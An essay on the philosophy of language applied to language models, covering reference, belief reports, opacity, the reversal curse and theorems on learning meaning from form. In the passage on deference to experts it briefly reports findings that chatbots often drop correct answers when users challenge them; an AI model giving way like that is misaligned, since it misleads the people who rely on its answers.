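Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the requirement that Grindrod drops. In one of their cases, Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement is false. If so, her word "bat" must have referred to flying mammals, and they infer that her intention made it do so.

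They extend the point to all words. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, and any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. Something about the speaker must determine which language she is using. When she says "bat", it is enough that her concept of the flying mammal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, led her to speak. She need not consciously think about which one she means.

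They think a history of use cannot replace the intention. Kripke required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same bearer as the person they learned it from. They quote his remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it for the emperor, even though the name came from talk about him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models could have even implicit intentions of this kind. A model breaks text into numbered fragments, and "bat" gets the same number whatever it means. Training teaches the model to predict fragments, and a model of the same design can learn from protein sequences. We treat the output as though a competent speaker had written it. This gives it what they call ersatz meaning, which is why people can still learn from it.

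The argument from numbered fragments is weaker than it looks, because the model changes its representation of a word as it takes in the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models generally distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, such as "racket" near "tennis" and "racket" near "din". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that something must still connect one vector with animals and the other with sport. That objection is better, but it applies to unambiguous words too, and externalists answer it by appealing to the history of the words.

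Stone and Stojnić deny that intentions fix the meanings of words even when people speak. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats" by a slip of the tongue. Her statement is false, not meaningless, and she loses the point. On their account, she used the word that her mental dictionary supplied, and its meaning comes from that word's history. This also explains the case of the bat, because Sita's mental dictionary supplied the word for the mammal. Sita's intention matches the word she selected, so her case cannot show which of them matters. The quiz case can, because the contestant's intention and word differ and the word determines what she said.

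On this view, the aardvark's name is a new word with an old spelling. Chatbots also select words, so the words they produce have their usual meanings, just as a chess program's output counts as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. But a behavioural test could not confirm this directly, because it would record only the string "racket", not which of the two words with that spelling the system selected.

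Pronouns are a harder case for Stone and Stojnić. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if she was doing something similar to what Phil did. They argue that linguistic rules fix the pronoun once the relation between the clauses is settled. If a chatbot produced the sentence with no other context, it is unclear what would settle that relation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that such a sentence has no definite meaning, but this would not make all of a chatbot's sentences meaningless.

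Hattiangadi and Schoubye direct their last argument against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the syntax of English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on English\* texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to whether text is intelligible. An externalist can accept this case, which resembles Twin Earth, without accepting that the outputs are meaningless. A photocopier would also treat matching pages of English and English\* alike, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally keep the meaning of their originals.

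One can also accept that meaning requires intentions and hold that chatbots have them. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They treat it as an observation that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They point out that a system can be autocomplete without being *just* autocomplete, and that we do not conclude that children lack minds when they say bizarre things. Both points refute bad arguments against machine minds, but neither shows that a chatbot has intentions. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system.

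### What questioning can still establish

Even if reference depends on history and surroundings, behaviour can show how competently a system uses a word. Rhee points out that we cannot inspect the connection between other people's words and things either. We judge that someone is talking about Paris from how they answer questions, draw distinctions, accept corrections and carry on a conversation. A chain of use also does not explain how a system distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, whereas questions can show whether it does. But competence is not the same as reference, since Luke refers to Peano with hardly any competence, and the models on the two planets use "water" equally competently but refer to different liquids.

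Questions can also reveal whether a model uses names as Kripke described. A researcher might tell a model that Orsolya Brandt is known only for inventing a certain valve, and then that newly found letters prove a colleague invented it. If the model concludes that Brandt did not invent the valve, it is treating the name as tied to a person, whereas if it concludes that the colleague was Brandt, it is treating the name as short for "the inventor of the valve". The name should be invented, because a model may have learned the standard verdict on Kripke's Gödel example from philosophy texts.

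Deference to experts is another sign of membership in a speech community, and a researcher can test whether a model accepts a botanist's correction of its use of "beech". But Stone and Stojnić cite findings that chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. Accepting the botanist's correction is evidence of deference only if the model resists similar corrections from people who know nothing about trees.

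Behaviour is also evidence about history. Ants might trace one sentence about Peano by chance, but they would not then answer questions about him. A system that can do so almost certainly got the name, directly or indirectly, from people who used it. Mistakes can be especially informative. If Luke credits Peano with Gödel's proof, the error suggests which article he read, much as scholars use shared copying errors to tell that one manuscript descends from another. A researcher who has a language model's training text can search it for the article. For the models on Earth and Twin Earth, the search would find the same strings, so the researcher would also have to find out who wrote them and what liquid was in the writers' rivers.

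## Superman and Clark Kent: when substitution fails, what does behaviour show?

Even if a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, we don't yet know what the model believes about him, if it believes anything. People can know one person under two names and hold different beliefs under each. If we treat the Superman comics as history, Lois Lane has seen Superman fly but thinks her colleague Clark Kent can't, because she doesn't know they are the same man. "Lois believes that Superman flies" is true, but replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" makes it false. "Believes that" therefore creates an opaque context, in which swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true.

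### From applying a word to believing something

Suppose a tester points at people and asks Lois whether the word "flies" applies to them. A man in a cape passes the window, she says yes, and the tester writes down "Lois applied 'flies' to Superman". The argument from opacity aims to show that no number of such records entails that Lois believes that Superman flies:

1. "Lois applied 'flies' to Superman" stays true if we put "Clark Kent" for "Superman", because it relates Lois and a word to a man, whatever we call him.
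2. Suppose that records of this kind entailed "Lois believes that Superman flies".
3. The validity of an argument does not depend on which name it uses. The same records with "Clark Kent" in place of "Superman" would therefore entail "Lois believes that Clark Kent flies".
4. By step 1 the rewritten records are also true, so Lois would believe that Clark Kent flies.
5. She does not believe this, so the records do not entail the report in step 2.

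The argument also applies to dispositions. "Lois would apply 'flies' to Superman if she saw him take off" stays true if we replace "Superman" with "Clark Kent". If the tester describes Lois's dispositions by naming the objects she responds to, even a complete description of them does not entail the belief report.

But evidence rarely entails what it supports. Footprints in the snow are good evidence that somebody walked past, though they do not entail it. The argument only rules out defining Lois's beliefs in terms of records like these, so a tester can still infer her beliefs from her behaviour as a hypothesis.

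### Chisholm's conclusion and Quine's

Chisholm wanted to rule out such definitions. In *Perceiving* he gave three marks of the sentences he called intentional. The first is that the sentence can be true whether or not its object exists, as Diogenes could look for an honest man whether or not there were any. The second is that a belief can be correctly reported whether or not it is true, as James can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are. The third is opacity, which means that replacing one description of a person with another can change whether the sentence is true. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew then that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. Brentano's thesis then becomes the claim that we need such sentences to describe what people think, but not to describe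 the physical world.

Opacity alone is a poor sign that a sentence is about a mind. Carnap's operator N also prevents us from swapping expressions with the same extension, and logical necessity is not a mental state. Quotation marks prevent it too, even though spelling can be described in physical terms. For example, "'Superman' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "Clark Kent" replaces the name inside the quotation marks.

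Quine agreed with Chisholm that talk of belief cannot be reduced to talk of behaviour. In section 45 of *Word and Object* he tied this to his own thesis about translation. When we report what a foreigner believes, we put his belief into our words, so if there is no fact about which translation is correct, there is no fact about which report is correct either. One could respond by giving psychology a vocabulary of its own, but Quine took the irreducibility to show "the baselessness of intentional idioms". He still thought talk of beliefs was practically indispensable in daily life. He compared reporting a belief to acting, in which we imagine ourselves in the other person's state of mind and say what would then come naturally to us. But he thought a description of the ultimate structure of reality would mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms, and would report their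 words only by direct quotation.

The argument from opacity shows that one vocabulary does not entail the other. Both men accepted that, so the argument doesn't favour either of them. They disagreed over whether belief reports state facts that the behavioural vocabulary leaves out. "Lois believes that Superman flies" explains why she shouts for Superman and not for Clark when she falls off a roof. Quine could answer that we can predict the same shout from a sufficiently detailed record of what she has seen and said.

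### Recording the exact words

Quine's exception for direct quotation suggests the main reply to the argument. The tester should have reported that Lois answered yes to the string "Does Superman fly?" and no to the string "Does Clark Kent fly?", instead of reporting that she applied a word to Superman. One cannot swap the names inside those quotation marks, so step 1 fails. If Lois is looking at people instead of reading questions, the tester can record the light that reaches her eyes, as Quine did when he defined stimulus meaning. That light differs between a man in a cape and a man in glasses. The reply suits language models especially well because their inputs are strings.

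Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked thirteen models about 14,672 facts, referring to each person or thing both by the title of its Wikipedia article and by other names that redirect to that article. The open model Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's. Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model gave the right sport for "Pepillo II" but the wrong one for "José García Castro", who is the same man. In a preliminary check, Pythia-12B gave inconsistent results on 23.7% of such pairs. Pythia dates from 2023, but the newer models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini, were not perfectly consistent either.

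A tester who wrote only "the model was right about Guetta's job" would miss all this. Recording the strings recovers the distinction between the names, so the reply succeeds to that extent.

It is less clear that the recovered difference is a difference in belief. Lois believes that Superman and Clark Kent are two men. Pythia may encode nothing about whether Guetta is Jack Back, or it may connect the two names and still fail to retrieve the fact when given the rarer one. Nishida and colleagues found some evidence of a connection. In the models whose training text they could examine, accuracy under a given name tended to rise with how often the text mentioned the person under any name, even after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question. When they asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same thing, it did only modestly well.

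Recording the exact strings also captures too many differences. Pythia answered correctly for the baseball player Stan Coveleski but said "actor" when the researchers misspelled his name as "Covaleski". It seems odd to credit the model with one belief about Coveleski and another about Covaleski. Somebody has to decide which differences between strings matter, because the record doesn't determine which ones do.

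### Two readings of a belief report

In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), Quine described Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and suspects he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he takes to be a pillar of the community. They are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy?

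Quine distinguished two readings of a belief report. On the relational reading, the report is about a particular man, Ortcutt, whom Ralph believes to be a spy. It is true whatever name or description we use for Ortcutt. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, but Ralph is not being illogical, because he doesn't know that the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach are the same person. On the notional reading, the report's truth depends on how Ralph thinks of the man, so "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true and "Ralph believes that the man at the beach is a spy" is false.

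The argument from opacity therefore affects only notional reports, for which the tester needs the strings. The relational report "Lois believes of Superman that he flies" stays true when "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman", just as the tester's first records did, and those records are the right kind of evidence for it. But a tester who has only the strings "Superman" and "Clark Kent" cannot tell that they name one man, so he cannot tell that the relational report is about Clark Kent. He would have to learn that from the history of the names. For Pythia, the researchers used Wikipedia's redirects to find which names referred to the same thing.

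### Pierre's two sentences

Kripke thought people had been too quick to blame substitution. In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) he imagined Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French and has heard so much about the beauty of "Londres" that he says "Londres est jolie". Pierre later moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating. He never learns that this is the city he had heard about. He now says "London is not pretty", but when asked in French, he still says "Londres est jolie".

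Kripke used two principles that we rely on every day. If a normal speaker sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence, he believes what it says. And if a sentence is true, a correct translation of it is true. By the first principle, a French speaker can report, from Pierre's French answer, that he believes that Londres is pretty. By the second, the English translation of that report is true, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. By the first principle alone, he also believes that London is not pretty. Pierre may be a brilliant logician, but logic could not reveal the contradiction to him, because he doesn't know that Londres and London are the same city.

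Nobody in this story replaces one name with another name for the same thing in the same language, and the tester's record contains every string that anyone has put to Pierre and every answer he gave. We can add that he thinks the city he heard about is pretty and the city he lives in is not, which is enough for most purposes. Kripke's complaint was that this still leaves open whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Nobody would have denied that he believed it before he left France, and he still asserts it in French, so there are objections both to saying that he never believed it and to saying that he gave the belief up when he moved.

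A second case involves only one name. Peter learns the name "Paderewski" from a concert programme and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. Later he hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski, assumes that this is somebody else, and denies that Paderewski had musical talent, because he has a low opinion of politicians' musical gifts. In fact, the pianist and the statesman were the same man. Peter can therefore answer the same question with yes or no, depending on which conversation he has just had. If the tester records that conversation too, the inputs differ again. But the tester then has to work out from the rest of the conversation which way Peter is thinking of the man, because the wording of the question no longer shows it.

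Language models have a weakness that partly resembles Pierre's. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that models often retrieve a fact in the language associated with it but not in another. Pierre, however, has contradictory opinions, while a model that fails in Swahili may have none. For models, unlike for Pierre, there is also the question of whose beliefs these are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the beliefs of the underlying model, of the model in one conversation, and of a persona it adopts. If a model calls London pretty in a French conversation and ugly in an English one, we could ascribe the two opinions to two believers, neither of which would contradict itself. Kripke's puzzle would return if the model gave both answers in the same conversation.

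The same study considers models that put an event's probability at 60% but refuse a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such mismatches are much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker ones, the answers can sometimes come from a single internal estimate that the model converts into numbers differently for each kind of question. That would be a reason to credit the model with one poorly reported belief rather than two beliefs, but the answers alone would not be enough to tell which it has.

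### How alike must two sentences be?

If only some differences between strings matter to belief, we need a rule for telling which ones do. Carnap looked for one in *Meaning and Necessity*. Sameness of intension was not strict enough for him, because belief contexts are neither extensional nor intensional. For example, John may assent to "Scott is human or not human" but not to some long theorem of logic that he cannot follow, although both hold in every state-description and so have the same intension.

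Carnap then proposed a stricter relation, intensional isomorphism. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they have the same structure and each part of one has the same intension as the matching part of the other. "2 + 5 is greater than 3" is intensionally isomorphic to "II + V is greater than III", but not to "7 is greater than 3", which has a single numeral in place of the sum. On Carnap's analysis, John believes that D if and only if there is a sentence, in some language, that is intensionally isomorphic to "D" and to which John is disposed to respond affirmatively. This is a more careful version of the reply about exact strings, because it allows for Karl to believe that the moon is blue without knowing any English.

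Names do not fit easily into this scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an identity sentence with two different simple names is logically false in Carnap's example languages. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" therefore cannot both be simple names of one man in these languages, and at least one must be a description, such as "the man in the cape". The two expressions then differ in intension, so Carnap can explain why swapping them changes which belief is attributed to Lois.

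In the 1962 lecture *Modalities and Intensional Languages*, the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus held instead that a proper name is only a tag. If "a" and "b" tag the same thing, "a is b" means no more than "a is a", and we can swap the tags in any context that is not about the names themselves. If she was right, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same intension, and the difference in Lois's beliefs has to come from something finer than intension.

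Marcus complained that Quine grouped all the troublesome contexts under the label "referential opacity", and she wanted to distinguish them. She used a joke at his expense to show that substitution needs a stricter standard in knowledge contexts than in necessity contexts. Her own system had two definitions of identity, which she had proved necessarily equivalent. When Quine reviewed the paper, he knew that the first definition was equivalent to itself but not that it was equivalent to the second.

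Church found that Carnap's relation was still too weak. Fermat's last theorem illustrates the problem. Let "P" mean "is a positive whole number less than 3", and let "Q" mean "is a positive whole number n for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers". Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so we know that P and Q apply to the same numbers, 1 and 2, in every possible case. "Some number is Q but not P" and "Some number is P but not P" therefore have the same structure, and their matching parts have the same intensions. But a mathematician in 1950 who thought Fermat was wrong could have believed the first sentence without believing the second, which is a contradiction. Church therefore required the matching parts to be synonymous, not just to have the same intension.

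In 1950 the philosopher Benson Mates raised an objection that seems to defeat any such remedy. Take two sentences that are as close in meaning as possible, such as "The concert began" and "The concert commenced", and compare these:

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the concert began believes that the concert began.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the concert began believes that the concert commenced.

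The first is presumably true. The second is false if even one person doubts it, and some philosopher probably does. If so, the two sentences about the concert are not interchangeable in every context, and by the same reasoning no two different sentences are.

Church answered Mates in 1954 by translating into German. German has no everyday single word for "fortnight" and uses its phrase for fourteen days, so a Mates pair about fortnights becomes the same German sentence written twice. Nobody could doubt the second copy and not the first. Church concluded that the English doubter is in doubt about English, for instance about whether one phrase is true of everyone the other is true of. This is a good answer for the theory of belief, but it doesn't help a tester much, because someone unsure about the word "commenced" and someone unsure about the concert may both say no to the same string. The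 tester has to ask what they take "commenced" to mean, and their answer is another string to interpret.

Quine thought there was no single standard for how far a report may depart from the original words. In *Word and Object*, he wrote that it depends on why we are reporting them. The difference between "began" and "commenced" may matter to a court hearing a witness, but it won't matter to a friend who missed a concert and wants to hear about it.

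### Facts that a model gives in one direction

Carnap's criterion also separates "a is b" from "b is a" when "a" and "b" differ in intension, because the corresponding parts then differ. For people this seems too strict. Someone who believes that Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film surely also believes that the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. But in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and found that the models could describe Barrington when given her name but did no better than chance at naming her when given the description. They called this the reversal curse, and found it with real facts too. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

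These models are old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out that exchanging A and B does not always produce a valid reversal. If a film has two directors, "the director is Daphne" does not follow from "Daphne is a director". Models can generally reverse a fact they have just read in the prompt, but they have trouble reversing facts they learned in training.

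Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later looked for the cause. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, they trained small models from scratch on the family relations of invented people. For most families the text gave both directions, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for some it gave only one. In the best settings, the models inferred the missing relation over 95% of the time if the question named A and asked for B, the order in which the names had appeared. They did much worse when the question named B and asked for A. So the models had learned how "father" and "son" are related, but failed because of the order of the words. Diffusion models, which do not produce text from left to right, did not have this problem.

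This affects what a tester may conclude from a wrong answer. If a model cannot say who directed the film, it may not believe that Barrington did, or it may have learned the fact in a form that it can recall only in the order it was learned. Similarly, most of us would have some trouble reciting the alphabet backwards, even though we don't doubt that P comes after O.

Changes to training can also remove much of the failure. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a one-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods in which a model fills in hidden parts of a sentence. On the invented celebrities, ordinary training left reversed accuracy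 near zero, while two of these methods reached 45.0% and 86.4%. When the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so that the model never had to supply it, accuracy fell back to zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked inside the models that had succeeded. They found that a model's internal state for the forward question was far from its state for the reverse question, whereas the two should be similar if the model had stored a single fact that it could use in both directions. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between that fact and certain others. The researchers concluded that the models had probably stored two entries, though they allow that they may have missed a more complicated connection between the two.

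Matching answers to both questions therefore do not show that the model has a single representation of the fact. But it may not need one to believe the fact. A child may have learned 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 as separate lines of a table, and we still say that she knows what seven eights are.

### "Do I believe that X?"

A tester may also want to know whether a model understands reports of other people's beliefs. This question concerns the model's grasp of the word "believes", and it can have a clear answer even if nobody knows whether the model has beliefs of its own.

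*Belief in the Machine* (Mirac Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called KaBLE. In one task the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whatever X is. A later version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions fell from 98.2% when X was true to 64.4% when X was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did better with other people's false beliefs, where accuracy fell by only 1.6% in newer models and 15.5% in older ones, according to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025).

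In terms of the substitution test, these models treated a belief context as if it were extensional. A model that says yes to true claims and no to false ones answers as though "I believe that" meant "It is true that".

The model might have misunderstood "believe", or it might have answered a different question from the one it was asked. Nguyen and Salim (2026) give good evidence for the second explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They gave the same task to ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. On average, accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones with "believe" and 50 points higher with "vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "seriously doubt".

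They also read the models' written reasoning, with another model's help, and found that in about 43% of it the models mainly checked whether X was true. On false claims, the answers that followed such reasoning were right 25.1% of the time, against 75.8% for the rest. Adding an instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions, while an instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37.2%.

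A single sentence in the prompt could not have taught the models what "believe" means, so they must already have been able to handle the belief report much of the time. The original score measured their habit of correcting people as well as their understanding. Some errors remained, and Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' closed models, so their results don't establish the current state of the art.

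### A test with two names

KaBLE varies whether the belief is true, while the false-belief task, the best-known test of reasoning about minds, varies what a character has seen. In that task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. Neither test gives one thing two names. Evelo and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that evaluations of language models had not explicitly contrasted extensional with intensional interpretation. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) looked for opacity in models' internal representations, but swapping names in a belief report is not yet a standard test of a model's output.

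A model could pass the false-belief task without any special understanding of minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct does it. They compared stories about beliefs with stories about photographs, which go out of date when the scene changes, and with short Python programs. In Python, one command gives a list a second name, so that a change made under one name shows up under the other, while another command makes a copy, which keeps its old contents. Largely the same components in the middle of the network registered that a belief, a photograph or a copy no longer matched the current facts, and later components then retrieved the answer. Adding the internal signal for an out-of-date photograph while the model processed a belief story shifted its preference towards the out-of-date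 answer about as strongly as adding the signal from belief stories did. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model also does something specific to belief.

In the Python example, the program with two names for one list is transparent, meaning that whatever is true of the list under one name is true of it under the other. Lois's beliefs behave more like the copy, since what she learns about Superman doesn't change what she thinks of Clark.

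A substitution test could use an invented story, since a model will have read a good deal about Lois Lane. Suppose that Mirela, the town's pharmacist, sings at a club in a mask and calls herself the Lark. Owen buys his aspirin from Mirela and assumes that she can't sing. He has also heard the Lark and thinks she sings beautifully. A tester could ask:

- Can Mirela sing? (Yes.)
- Does Owen believe that the Lark can sing? (Yes.)
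- Does Owen believe that Mirela can sing? (No.)

Three right answers would not be enough. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models answer differently when a story says outright that a character "thinks" something, and suggests that the word may push them towards answers in which the belief differs from the facts. A model with this habit could get the last question right by accident. The tester therefore needs a second version, in which Owen goes backstage and sees the Lark take off her mask, so that the answer to the last question becomes yes. A model that always answers as if belief and fact differ will get the second version wrong, and a model that answers according to whether Mirela can in fact sing will get the first wrong. To get both right, a model has to use what Owen knows about who the Lark is.

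A tester could also ask whether, in the first version, there is anyone behind the pharmacy counter whom Owen believes to be a good singer. The answer is yes on Quine's relational reading and no on the notional reading, so the tester should put the question to some people before marking a model's answer wrong.

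## Testing whether two expressions are equal: what text can and cannot teach

Owen could learn that Mirela is the Lark from the local newspaper, without going backstage. A sentence like "The Lark is Mirela" asserts that two expressions stand for the same thing, and a language model's training text contains many such sentences. It has been proved that assertions of this kind are enough for a learner to work out the meaning of some artificial languages, but not others.

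### Tests inside programs

Bender and Koller, whose octopus knew only the form of the islanders' messages, similarly argued that a learner who had seen only the text of programs could not learn what the programs do when run. But they acknowledged that programmers write tests into their code. In Python, the line `assert x == 3` stops the program with an error unless x equals 3. Programmers mostly keep tests that pass, so a learner who often sees `x = 3` followed by `assert x == 3` has some evidence of what the first line does.

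*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such tests could ever be enough for a perfect learner with unlimited data. The learner gets more help than ordinary text would give, because it can pick two expressions and a context and ask a function called an assertion oracle whether the expressions have the same value there. (A string that makes no sense in a context has a special null value there.) A learner that fails even with the oracle would also fail with whatever tests programmers happened to write.

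They call success emulation, and it has two stages:

1. A first program turns each expression into a representation, such as a number. It can question the oracle, but it has to finish after finitely many steps.
2. A second program receives two of these representations and a context. Without the oracle, it decides whether the two expressions have the same value in that context.

A class of languages is emulatable if one pair of programs gets all these decisions right for every language in the class. The learner can therefore be designed for the class, but not for a particular language in it.

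The positive result applies to languages that Merrill and colleagues call strongly transparent. In such a language, every meaningful expression has a value on its own and keeps that value in every context where the expression makes sense. Sums of whole numbers form a strongly transparent language, since "2+6" has the value 8 both on its own and in "2+6+4". Python is not strongly transparent, because x can have the value 3 in one program and 7 in another.

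### The first string with the same value

Merrill and colleagues proved that the class of all strongly transparent languages is emulatable. The proof gives each value a standard name. For sums of whole numbers it works like this:

1. List every string of digits and plus signs, starting with the shortest. The list begins with the empty string, then 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, then the plus sign, then the strings of two characters.
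2. To represent "2+6", ask the oracle whether it has the same value as each string in turn. The first yes comes at "8".
3. Store the position of "8" in the list, which is 9 if we count the empty string as position 0.
4. To decide whether two expressions are equal, compare their stored numbers. "4+4" also gets 9, while "3+4" gets 8.

The search always ends, because the expression itself is in the list and equals itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value on their own. Strong transparency guarantees that they then have the same value in every context, so the second program can ignore the context. Merrill and colleagues extended the proof to other relations, such as entailment, though the learner then has to store a long table of answers for each expression instead of one number.

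The learner finds out which expressions are equal but not what any of them stands for. If we permuted the numbers that the numerals refer to and changed the meaning of the plus sign to match, the oracle would return the same answers and the learner would store the same positions. Merrill and colleagues accept that a learner without access to the world cannot identify which objects its words refer to, and ask only whether it can reproduce the relations between expressions.

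### A number that no finite search can rule out

For the negative result, Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages out of programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

The first two lines define a function, leq(), that returns True if 5 is less than M and False otherwise. The last line prints the result. Other programs in the language use a different number, n, instead of 5, and some print True directly rather than calling leq(). M has a fixed value, m, which the learner does not know. There is a language L_m for each m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a language L_∞ in which every number is less than M.

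In L_8, leq() has the same value as True in a program where n is 5, but not in one where n is 12. To emulate the language, the learner has to get this right for every n. Merrill and colleagues proved that no emulator can do so for the whole family:

1. Suppose there is an emulator, and run its first program on leq() and True in L_∞. It has to finish, so it asks only finitely many questions. Say that the largest number in any of them is 40.
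2. Now run it in L_41. All the numbers it asks about are less than 41, so the oracle returns the same answers as before, and the program produces the same representations.
3. The second program therefore receives the same input for both languages, and has to reach the same decision about any context, such as the one where n is 50.
4. But when n is 50, leq() is equal to True in L_∞ and not in L_41. The emulator is wrong about one of them.

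If the largest number is not 40, the same argument works with a larger m. The argument resembles the sceptic's argument about quus, which matches addition on every sum Nora has done and differs on later ones. But the sceptic denied any fact about what Nora meant, whereas here there is a fact about which language the learner faces.

The proof depends on including L_∞. Without it, the learner could ask about 0, 1, 2 and so on until the oracle answered no, and the number it had reached would be m. With L_∞ in the family, the oracle may never answer no, so the learner cannot tell when to stop.

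A learner that could keep revising its answer would do better. It could start by assuming that m is infinite, and revise this only if leq() was false for some n. It would always reach the right language eventually, though for L_∞ it could never confirm that its answer was final. The complete set of the oracle's answers therefore determines m. The theorem limits what a learner can identify from finite evidence, but does not show that the complete evidence fails to determine the meaning.

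E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner who sees endless grammatical strings, but is never told which strings are ungrammatical, has in general no guarantee of settling on the right grammar (cited in Cheng and Cotterell, 2026, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*). This holds even if the learner can revise their guesses forever. The learner in L_m is better off because the oracle also gives negative answers.

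In practice the difficulty in L_m may not matter much. If n never exceeds 1,000, the learner can find all it needs to know about m in ten questions, by halving the range of possibilities each time. The definition of emulation also allows no errors. A learner that took m to be infinite when it was a trillion would fail the definition, but it would go wrong only on programs containing enormous numbers. Merrill and colleagues suggest that later work could use a definition that tolerates some errors.

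### Seeing the context too late

The learner also has to finish its representation of leq() before it receives the value of n from the context. If it had been given n = 50 first, it would need only one oracle query, on whether leq() equals True in that context. This order makes sense for a language model that finishes training before it encounters a new program, but not for a coding agent that can run the program and read its output.

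Someone who already knows m does not need the oracle. Merrill and colleagues compare m to a cryptographic key, because anyone who has it can easily work out every program in the language. A learner who gets the rules of a language in advance is in a similar position. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five recent models the rules of two small programming languages with unfamiliar symbols. In one language they also reversed the conditions, so that a loop runs while its condition is false. The models judged whether pairs of programs were equivalent. GPT-6.1-Sol was right about all 200 pairs, while GPT-6-Luna was right about 66% in the language with reversed conditions and 91% in the other.

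These verdicts are weak evidence by themselves, because every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have got a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked for proofs that a computer could check. On the first attempt, 94% of Sol's proofs and 54.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's passed. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's error reports, Opus reached 97.5%. So the best current models can usually prove that two programs are equivalent under rules they have just read. But those rules were written in a language the models already knew, whereas the learner in L_m has only the oracle.

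### Pronouns and belief reports

Strong transparency is stricter than what philosophers call transparency, which only requires that a context not be opaque. In "She is tall", we can replace "she" with "Ada" whenever "she" refers to Ada without changing whether the sentence is true, so the context is transparent. But a language containing "she" is not strongly transparent, because "she" refers to different people on different occasions.

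In any one program, if leq() has the same value as True, swapping one for the other inside the brackets of the print command doesn't change what the program prints. So the negative theorem arises from an expression whose value changes with its context, not from opacity. The languages L_m contain nothing like "believes that".

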